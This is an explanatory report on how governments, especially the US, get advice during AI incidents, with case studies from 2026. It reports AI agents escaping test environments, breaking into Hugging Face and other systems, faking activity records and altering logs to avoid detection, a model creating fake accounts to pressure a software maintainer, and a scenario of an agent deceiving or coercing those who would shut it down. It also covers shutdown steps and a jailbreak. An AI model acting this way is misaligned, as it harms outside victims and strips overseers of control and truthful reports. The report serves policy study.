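# Who advises a head of government during a fast-moving AI incident

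## What does a head of government have to decide in an AI incident?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, enables or comes close to causing serious harm. Most incidents never need the attention of a head of government, the president or prime minister who leads the executive and takes its final decisions. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, that is a matter for its maker, a regulator or a court. The leader is needed when an event is so large or strange that departments disagree about what to do, or when it calls for powers only the leader holds. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, calls the most severe events "AI disasters". According to a summary by techUK, a British trade association, an AI disaster disrupts a community or a whole society and may exceed its capacity to cope. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident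 is an "AI hazard", and a leader may need to hear about a hazard well before anyone comes to harm.

Governments keep standing committees, rooms, staff and procedures ready for emergencies of every kind, including floods, bombings and epidemics. They also have playbooks for cyberattacks. The Future Society, a nonprofit that helps officials prepare for AI emergencies, finds almost nothing comparable for AI. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report incidents, but the group objects that "reporting is not response", since no US federal plan covers what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

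### Attacks and loss of control

Two kinds of incident are most likely to reach a leader. In the first, a spy agency or a criminal gang directs an attack and uses a model to find weak points, write code or run many intrusions at once. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests rules for raising the alarm on ten incidents, including a case of AI-assisted espionage by a state.

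The other is loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, adds that the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the same definition. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works on the subject and found that definitions vary widely.

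The choice of definition affects how advisers describe an incident to a leader. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models under test had escaped their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That arguably fits RAND's definition, but it falls well short of the Safety Report's because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. One adviser could therefore report a "loss of control" and another "a contained security breach" when both are describing the same event.

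The practical difference between an attack and a loss of control is whether anybody is in charge of the AI. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point out that misuse and ordinary breakdowns both have owners whom a government can order to act. An escaped system may have an owner who cannot stop it. Some cases fall between the two. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) describes three tests in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies after a vendor wrongly gave them internet access.

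### Technical response, coordination and advice

Once an incident begins, three jobs start more or less at once, and discussions of AI emergencies often run them together.

The technical response consists of finding the system, cutting off its access and repairing the damage, and private companies do most of it. Colgan and colleagues set out six escalating steps against an escaped AI. First, the company running the system and the developer that trained the model watch for trouble. Next, the developer or a cloud provider disconnects the system and revokes its credentials. If that fails, the developer shuts down the model, then the data centre's operator shuts down the facility, then network companies cut its connections. The last step is to cut the electricity. Colgan and colleagues name the government only at this step, alongside the utility and the grid operator, but it would also have to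 compel the network companies and might need a court order against the data centre.

Coordination means getting departments to act on the same facts without undoing one another's measures. Governments usually make one ministry or agency the lead department for each type of emergency. The health ministry, for example, might coordinate the response to an epidemic. AI incidents have no obvious lead department, because a single incident can affect intelligence, defence, policing, trade and infrastructure. For cyberattacks, the United States has a standing body called the Cyber Response Group. A presidential memorandum created it in 2016, and it brings senior national security officials together even when there is no incident. In a serious incident, the group can set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to coordinate operations, as happened in the SolarWinds breach of 2020. CNAS (2025) recommends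 a comparable group for AI.

Advising the leader is a narrower task. It means reducing the technical and departmental picture to a few choices, estimating the downsides of each, and being frank about how much is still unknown. In the United States, the National Security Council's cabinet-level Principals Committee prepares recommendations for the President. A person who excels at one of the three jobs may be badly placed to do another. The engineer who best understands how an AI agent is spreading cannot say whether a counterstrike would start a war, and an official chairing meetings of a dozen agencies has little time to brief anyone. Colgan and colleagues argue that current US proposals focus too much on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

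### The decisions that reach the top

Four decisions tend to go up to the leader, because each carries costs that no single department can accept on the country's behalf.

| Decision | Advice it needs | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to blame, and whether to retaliate | Intelligence, technical, legal, military | Intelligence and cyber agencies; the victim and the developer, for their logs; the defence ministry; government lawyers |
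| Whether to order a model or a network shut down | Technical, legal, economic | The developer, cloud and network companies; government testing bodies; government lawyers; economic ministries and infrastructure operators |
| What to tell the public | Technical, intelligence, economic, communications | The leader's own office; the lead department; emergency services |
| Whether to call a foreign leader | Diplomatic, intelligence, technical | The foreign ministry; the national security adviser; intelligence agencies |

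Much of this list matches the main concerns of the officials and analysts who took part in a RAND tabletop exercise, where participants discuss an invented crisis while playing the officials responding to it (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Such exercises are good for finding out what decision-makers would want to know, but they are much weaker evidence of what a real leader would do.

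Attribution means judging whether a state, a criminal group or an AI system acting without orders caused an attack. The other three decisions depend heavily on it. RAND's players held that an attack from China would be an act of war and call for forceful moves to pre-empt Beijing elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait, whereas an escaped AI would call for rapid cooperation with Beijing to lock down networks. A president could hardly do both at once. Until it is clear who or what is responsible, advisers can propose measures that make sense in either case. The players named several, including strengthening defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that an intruder may have compromised.

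The decision to order a shutdown goes to the head of government because of the disruption it could cause. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, each harsher measure needs approval at a higher level. An emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power needs approval from the highest political authority, because it could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

A far smaller order in June 2026 showed how many kinds of advice a shutdown requires. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the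 White House's lead adviser on AI, said Fable's safeguards could be bypassed to produce a usable cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the gap in the safeguards was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

Lawyers also disagreed. Rozenshtein judged export control law a plausible basis for the letter, but according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, no single legal regime squarely supports it. Future orders could also rest on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private companies for national defence. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the act is an awkward fit for disputes over AI safeguards because Congress designed its core powers for steel mills and tank factories. When that analysis appeared, the act's latest extension ran only through September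 2026.

Cutting the power is harder still. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do it both swiftly and lawfully if an AI system escaped tomorrow. Officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues are considering a moderately dangerous system on hardware that someone can locate, and they accept that legal obstacles might quickly disappear in a civilisational emergency. In July, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill in Congress that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. That would formally put the decision one level below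 the president, though it is hard to imagine a cabinet member taking so large a step alone. Three months later, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still found it unclear who would give such an order, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

Deciding what to tell the public takes more judgment than specialist knowledge, but a leader still needs technical advice on which systems people can safely use and economic advice on how a warning would affect banks and shops. RAND's players wanted messaging plans prepared in advance but could not agree on their content. Some would have asked civilians to help, even by destroying machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. People will expect a statement before it is clear who is responsible, and a leader who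 names a culprit on the first evening has already partly chosen a response.

A head of government may call a foreign leader to warn, accuse, ask for help or offer reassurance, and the diplomats drafting the call need to know which. In every run of the RAND exercise, participants wanted a back channel to Beijing that predated the crisis. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, similarly argues that officials should draft treaties and agreements in advance, because decision-makers in a crisis have little time and "should not negotiate from scratch". China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

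### What makes these incidents hard to advise on

An AI incident can stay hidden for days and then require a decision within hours. According to CNAS, available evidence suggests that OpenAI learned of its models' escape only about a week afterwards, when Hugging Face publicly described the break-in. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and for accidental ones proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. For a system that actively resists, Gruetzemacher's framework relies on deliberate steps taken with political approval. The most drastic of these requires great confidence about what is happening, which Gruetzemacher concedes may not come quickly.

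Warnings can come late partly because of the rules for escalating an incident. An escalation threshold is a condition, agreed in advance, that moves an incident up to the next level of government. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Where laws do set triggers, Gomez and colleagues found that most require confirmed harm. On their reading of California's law, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run a copy) is reportable only if it results in death, injury or property damage, and by then it may be too late for advice to be useful.

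Even a technically expert victim can remain unsure of the cause. Hugging Face could not tell whether the agents attacking it ran on a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or on an unrestricted model that anyone can download, according to an article in War on the Rocks by an executive whose firm sells AI software to military commands. The attackers were OpenAI's own models. An intelligent system can also add to the confusion. Colgan and colleagues sketch a case in which an agent gives its operator falsified logs for weeks, and they note that a capable system could deceive, persuade or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Advisers who rely on a company's monitoring data would then give the leader the system's false account.

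The people best able to interpret such evidence mostly work for a handful of companies. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) says these companies lack both national security expertise and commercial incentives to manage risks to the country, so neither they nor the government can advise a leader well alone. Governments have tried to build their own expertise through AI security institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. In July 2026, CNAS found that the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had roughly $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. Pay is another obstacle. The best-paid post in the 2025 budget request for US government AI evaluation earned $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus equity, for work on its evaluation team. The American centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation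 and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could give the testers a more direct route to the president, but it could also make them less independent.

A last difficulty, with few parallels in other emergencies, is that the tools for responding may depend on the technology that has failed. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender examining attack code from an attacker using it. The company turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model (Sherman, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, 2026). Government decisions can also remove tools. In February 2026 President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's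 products (Business Today, *Trump vs Anthropic*, 2026). The models that Anthropic withdrew in June can help governments, banks and hospitals find and patch flaws in their software, although the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that attackers could exploit the same ability. Before ordering a model switched off, a leader therefore needs someone in the room who knows which defenders are using it.

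## Who was briefed in the AI incidents of 2026?

At least seven episodes in 2026 could have called for a briefing to a president or prime minister. They range from a break-in by runaway AI agents to a week of computer outages in which AI turned out to play little part. The useful questions about each are who found out first, when the government heard, who briefed the leader, what officials decided and what is still secret. The companies have published a lot about their own involvement. Far less has emerged from the White House or Downing Street, and much of it comes from unnamed sources or from members of Congress demanding answers.

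### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's July incident is the best documented. The company was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI that about 1,200 agents had coordinated and about 700 had joined the attack.

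The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's chronology. The dates of contact between the companies and with the FBI come from Reuters reporting, summarised in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in a training run reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices some of this activity around the same time |
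| July 4–8 | Agents overload an internal server; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes its tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| Before July 20 | Hugging Face contacts the FBI |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI sets off an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, and the two companies speak for the first time |
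| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Sources disagree on these dates. Fortune (2026) put the entry into Hugging Face at July 9, but OpenAI later said that was the day an agent broke into an application hosted by another cloud company, Modal. The date when OpenAI understood what had happened matters more. Two people told Reuters that the company realised its agent was responsible after reading Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, but OpenAI dates the discovery to July 20. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies, but did not reply when asked what they were.

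The US government learned of the breach first from Hugging Face, which told the FBI that someone had broken in, and later from OpenAI, which told the Trump administration whose AI agents were responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI briefed the administration before its public announcement. If OpenAI's chronology is right, that briefing took place on July 20 or 21, and officials had about a day's notice at most. OpenAI could have told the government as early as July 16 if Reuters' sources are right.

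In between, the FBI knew about the attack but not who was behind it. A president who asked on July 17 whether China was responsible could not have gotten a confident answer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterwards that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most advanced models. It is unclear whether anyone told the FBI about this suspicion, and the bureau declined to comment to Fox Business. The tip would have been valuable, since a few phone calls to the leading labs might have identified the attacker days earlier.

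Reuters reported that Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had been briefed on the incident and was monitoring it. This does not establish whether Kratsios or anyone else briefed Trump. Trump knew about the subject by early August, when The Jerusalem Post reported that he was looking at controls on AI, but newspapers had covered the breach by then, so he could have learned of it without a briefing.

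OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also went to Washington in the week after the announcement. *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) said he was due to brief the administration on the company's most powerful model and press for its quick approval. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) described it as the same model that had hacked Hugging Face. That may be wrong, because OpenAI said the prototype behind the attack was never intended for release. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), 29 members of Congress asked whether the two models belonged to the same family. Kratsios and other officials needed to know this too, but Altman, who was best placed to tell them, was also seeking their permission to launch a product.

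The White House said it was monitoring the situation and, as far as outsiders can tell, did nothing more. No order to OpenAI has become public. OpenAI itself quarantined the research model's weights and paused part of the training of models it meant to release. The Jerusalem Post reported that Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters blamed the limited response on the President's ties to the technology industry. A less damning explanation for part of it is that OpenAI had begun stopping the tests on July 19, so there was little left to shut down by the time officials knew whom to contact.

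However, they were taking the company's word for that. On August 26, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an outside investigation of how the agents had behaved. Casar objected that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. That excluded the agents' first escapes in May and the week after July 13, when agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

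OpenAI could have known much sooner. The team that noticed forbidden internet access in late May did not convey its significance to the people who handled the server failure on July 5. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule shortens the delay inside the company before a president hears about an incident.

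No law clearly obliged OpenAI to tell anyone. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident in identical terms. Three of the four categories apply only once harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might not qualify, partly because nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. According to Casar's letter, investigators later found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs to avoid detection. That strengthens the case for deception, although a lawyer could still argue that a break-in with limited damage is weak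 evidence of catastrophic risk. Even if the breach did qualify, these are state laws, so a report would reach the President only indirectly.

The federal government had no obvious substitute. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's new framework for advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. The Hugging Face agents ran largely on an unreleased model.

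Several facts about the briefings remain undisclosed. The 29 members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency. Casar complained on September 2 that the company's written reply named none. That is hard to reconcile with the reports that OpenAI briefed the administration and that Kratsios received a briefing. OpenAI most likely did talk to officials and chose not to list them. A week after Casar's complaint, Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI also faced a Republican-led Senate investigation and that Senator Josh Hawley was demanding the details.

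### Mythos Preview and the June export order

In spring 2026 Anthropic briefed senior US officials about a hazard rather than an incident. It had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could quickly find and exploit serious software flaws, and judged it too dangerous for general release. The briefing took place before Anthropic gave the model to a small group of technology firms to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The public heard afterwards. By late April Anthropic and OpenAI had also briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

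Although the government had early notice, Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told The Hill that "the administration was not prepared to deal with this". It is unclear which official explained the model to Trump. Anthropic itself decided to hold the model back. Trump's clearest formal step was a June executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release.

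The government issued the June 12 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to react. The Commerce Department did not make its national security concern public. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators say officials later described the concern as a narrow "jailbreak", or way around the safeguards. It remains unclear who found the jailbreak, who took it to the White House, and whether Trump personally approved the order or learned of it later.

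Eighteen days of private negotiation followed. On June 26 the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and the models returned on July 1. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with one new filter, aimed at a single technique for discovering vulnerabilities. If one filter was enough, officials might have asked for it on June 12 and left the models running. That is easier to see in hindsight, and the department may have had intelligence it has not released. Still, somebody should have presented that option to whoever made the decision.

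The senators' questions are a fair description of the advice that was needed. The senators ask how officials distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that the company can repair, and an ability too dangerous to allow. They also ask how a company can present technical evidence before a decision and appeal afterwards. Their warning about the economic effects is weaker. They note that the share price of a Chinese AI company on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the order, but share prices move for many reasons, and the senators' letter contains no evidence that customers switched.

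The order also affected OpenAI, which limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 model on June 26 after discussions with the administration. There is no comparable published order for OpenAI, so it is hard to know what its executives were told to do and what they volunteered.

### Tests that reached real people

The Hugging Face breach was one of several cases in which a model under test acted on the real world. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, it described a separate incident in which a model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. OpenAI paused that model. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its own models. A government was closely involved in two further cases.

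In July, Britain's AI Security Institute was running a cyber test on Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted. It published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

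In this case a government body was running the test, so the state did not have to wait for a company to report the incident. It is not public whether anyone told the Prime Minister before October, and there may have been little reason to, since no harm was done. The institute's follow-up work would still have been useful in a briefing, because a minister might well have assumed that a clear warning would stop the model. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often.

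The institute was still in an awkward position. In a serious emergency, ministers would want it to explain what a model was doing and why. In July it would also have had to explain why its own test had let the model reach a stranger. It had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the letter from Casar and colleagues, the institute revealed on August 4 that agents using that model had twice dealt with real outside accounts or services without permission during cyber tests.

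In the other case, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. This was the first matter taken up by the Super Intelligence Force, the US task force on AI that Trump announced in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders responded by warning every AI company that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. The wording suggests that slow notice annoyed them at least as much as the applications did.

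The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and so has an obvious way to reach the President, but it is not clear whether Trump heard about the visa applications from Clayton, from somebody else or at all.

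### The November outages

Between November 11 and 17, computer failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. After the summer's events, AI was an obvious possible cause. The Associated Press covered the week in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

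The organisations whose systems failed knew first, and two of them were federal agencies, so the government could learn of the failures without a tip from a developer. It still needed a judgment on whether they had a common cause. The government and the companies said they had found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

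A president would want to know whether the advisers meant that there was no link or only that they had found no evidence of one. The November failures complicated the question further. AI models have been finding large numbers of software flaws, and organisations' hurried repairs can themselves break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this kind of patching. An adviser asked whether AI was responsible would therefore have had to answer that no AI had attacked anyone, but that AI had probably helped cause at least one of the failures. A leader who heard only part of that answer might have ignored a real problem with the pace of repairs or started looking for an enemy.

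It may have helped that Clayton both oversaw the intelligence agencies and chaired the AI task force. No publicly known emergency decision about AI followed, which was probably the right result.

### The cryptography findings

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discoveries came from tests of unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies say they told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

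The date they told the government is not public, but it was probably by December 2, when the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The new findings do not affect those standards, and it would be a strange coincidence if the agency had issued that advice without knowing about the discoveries. Officials therefore probably had at least three days' notice, and perhaps much more.

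The US government then briefed Britain's cyber agency. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. It agreed with the companies that there was no immediate threat to the public. This gave British ministers a second technical opinion from their own agency, which the White House appears to have lacked during the first days of the Hugging Face affair. It is not public who briefed Trump or the Prime Minister, or whether either had to approve the sharing.

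The main decisions were to speed up the switch to new encryption and to keep the details secret. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Because the announcement didn't name an algorithm, people guessed which one was affected, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. Economic advisers could have predicted that people would ask about banks and had an answer ready for the day of the announcement.

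### How the cases compare

| Case | Who knew first | When the government heard | Who briefed the leader | Main decision | Still undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring | Anthropic | Before the limited release | Unknown | Anthropic withheld general release; voluntary federal review followed in June | What advisers recommended to Trump |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Unknown | By June 12 | Unknown | Export controls, lifted on June 30 | The full security finding; who approved the order |
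| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face knew of the break-in; OpenAI traced the source | FBI before July 20; administration before the July 21 announcement | Unknown; Kratsios received a briefing | Monitoring | What OpenAI told officials and when |
| British test of Mythos 5, July | AI Security Institute | A government body ran the test | Unknown | Investigation, published in October | Whether the Prime Minister heard beforehand |
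| Visa applications, autumn | Probably Anthropic | By mid-October | Unknown | Warning to all AI companies | How long notice took |
| Outages, November | The organisations affected | Immediately for federal systems | Unknown | No public emergency measures on AI | How far AI-driven patching contributed |
| Cryptography, December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably by December 2 | Unknown | Faster move to newer encryption; details withheld | Which algorithms are weak |

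Governments got the most useful notice when a developer discovered a dangerous ability in its own model before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic could choose when to brief officials about Mythos Preview, and both companies could do the same with their cryptography findings. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was among the last to know about its own model's role. Better communication between companies and the White House would not have fixed that, although better monitoring at OpenAI might have. The sample is skewed because most of these cases became public after a company, a victim or a government institute chose to publish. Incidents that everyone involved kept quiet would not appear in the table, and may well follow a different pattern.

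The severity of the government's response did not match the harm. The toughest known measure of the year, the June export order, responded to a jailbreak with no publicly reported victim. When agents broke into a real company a month later, the White House monitored the situation. There are good reasons for the difference, since Fable 5 was in public use and Commerce had a legal tool it thought would fit, whereas OpenAI's research model was already being taken offline. But the difference is also consistent with each decision depending on which officials happened to be involved.

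The column on who briefed the leader is almost empty, but leaders may still have been briefed, since advice to a president on national security is usually confidential, with good reason. The names of the responsible offices don't need to be confidential, yet in August five senators could not work out which offices those were. They wrote to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and the national cyber director, and asked all six which agencies and officials evaluate a model's risk and decide what to do about it.

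## Who advises the President of the United States?

The senators' question is easier to answer for national security in general than for AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025), which President Trump signed on January 20, 2025, sets the rules for the National Security Council (NSC), the group of senior officials that he chairs. It also covers the committees beneath the council and how their recommendations reach the President. These rules were still in force in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) set up a new committee under them.

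### From the Situation Room to the President

Urgent news usually reaches the White House through the Situation Room, a secure complex in the West Wing. Duty officers there monitor reports from the military and the intelligence agencies around the clock and decide whom to alert. They are well placed to hear about a missile launch or a coup, but an AI incident may begin inside a private company, in which case they depend on an agency to pass on the news.

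The duty officers most need to reach the National Security Adviser. This presidential aide sets the National Security Council's agenda, has its papers prepared and records the President's decisions. When the council deals with homeland security, it meets as the Homeland Security Council, and the Homeland Security Adviser takes over these duties.

A routine question passes through three committees on its way up:

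- A Policy Coordination Committee, mostly of assistant secretaries, works out the options. A member of the NSC staff chairs it.
- The Deputies Committee, made up of departments' second-ranking officials, checks that the question is ready for a decision.
- The Principals Committee, at cabinet level, settles what it can and prepares recommendations for the President. The National Security Adviser chairs it.

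An explainer from Harvard's Belfer Center describes a system in which, "theoretically", options flow up and decisions flow down.

The Principals Committee votes, and it reaches consensus if every voting member backs the same option or formally abstains. Otherwise the matter goes to the full NSC. The members vote separately on whether the President needs to be involved, and if one objects to leaving the President out, the question goes to the President. An energy secretary with a vote could therefore take an AI incident to the President even if every other member thought the departments should handle it.

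The NSC staff summarize the facts and options for the President. The White House memorandum requires them to set out the risks and costs of each option and to report officials' disagreements "with accuracy and fidelity". This matters in an AI incident because experts may disagree about what a system can do. The memorandum sets no minimum time for any of these steps, and the President may join any meeting at any level, so in an emergency the whole process can take place in one meeting or conference call.

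The regular attendees of the National Security Council (NSC) are a poor match for an AI incident. Its members include the secretaries of state, the treasury, defence, energy and the interior, and the attorney general. The director of national intelligence, the head of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally attend as advisers without a vote. The White House counsel and the NSC's own lawyer have standing invitations, but the science adviser, the National Cyber Director and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency do not. The commerce secretary is not a member, although the Commerce Department issued the June order against Anthropic's models and houses the government's main civilian testing centre for AI. The National Security Adviser can invite any of them, but has to remember to do so, possibly in the middle of the night. By contrast, the head of the White House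 office for pandemic preparedness is a member by law.

### The 2016 cyber directive

An AI-driven attack would probably come under Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama signed in July 2016. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently endangers computers, data or the infrastructure they control. The definition applies whoever or whatever caused the event, so it can cover an attack by a runaway AI agent as well as one by a criminal gang.

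The directive divides the federal response into three lines of effort, which run at the same time under different lead agencies:

- **Threat response** means investigating the attack, working out who did it and finding ways to disrupt it. The Justice Department leads through the FBI.
- **Asset response** means helping victims protect and repair their systems and finding others at risk. The Department of Homeland Security leads, through a centre whose work the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since taken over.
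- **Intelligence support** means building a picture of the threat and identifying what the government does not know. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads.

A federal agency that is a victim also has to keep its own services running, a job the government normally leaves to the company when the victim is private.

The Cyber Response Group connects this work to the President. It receives updates, weighs options and sends recommendations to the Deputies Committee when it needs higher-level guidance. According to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), its usual participants come from the main security departments, the intelligence agencies, the Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The AI testing centre can pass on its findings through Commerce. The science adviser is not among the usual participants.

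A Cyber Unified Coordination Group handles day-to-day coordination in a serious incident. The Principals, the Deputies or the Cyber Response Group can create one, as can any two participating agencies by requesting it. The group forms automatically if a significant incident affects a company on the homeland security secretary's list of infrastructure where an attack could be catastrophic. It can include private companies, so an AI developer's engineers could work alongside the FBI. But the group cannot give orders to its members' agencies, which keep control of their own people and powers. When it dissolves, the chair of the Cyber Response Group must commission a review, with a report due in 30 days.

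Officials published a severity scale alongside the directive. Level 0 is an unsubstantiated or inconsequential event. Harm to public safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence is unlikely at level 1 and possible at level 2. Demonstrable harm to these is likely at level 3, and significant harm is likely at level 4. Level 5 is an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives. Incidents at level 3 or above count as "significant" and trigger the special coordination arrangements.

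The scale works reasonably well for ordinary cyberattacks because it focuses on consequences. It is less suited to an AI system that has escaped but so far done nothing, because the score might rise from 1 to 5 within two days. An adviser would need to tell the President both the current score and how quickly it could change.

#### Is it still in force?

The existing policy is probably still in force, although the government may have replaced it in secret. Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported, citing four people familiar with the plans, that the administration intended to revise the policies governing its cyber operations and its response to major foreign attacks. The strategy came out in March 2026 but did not settle whether the existing policy still applies. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, described the strategy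 as a high-level document without legal or operational detail.

The memoranda of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of whether the 2016 directive still applies. Trump's NSC rules override earlier directives on how the council is organised, but only where they conflict. The June 2026 memorandum on the security of government systems cancels two older directives by name, but not the 2016 directive, which no public order has revoked.

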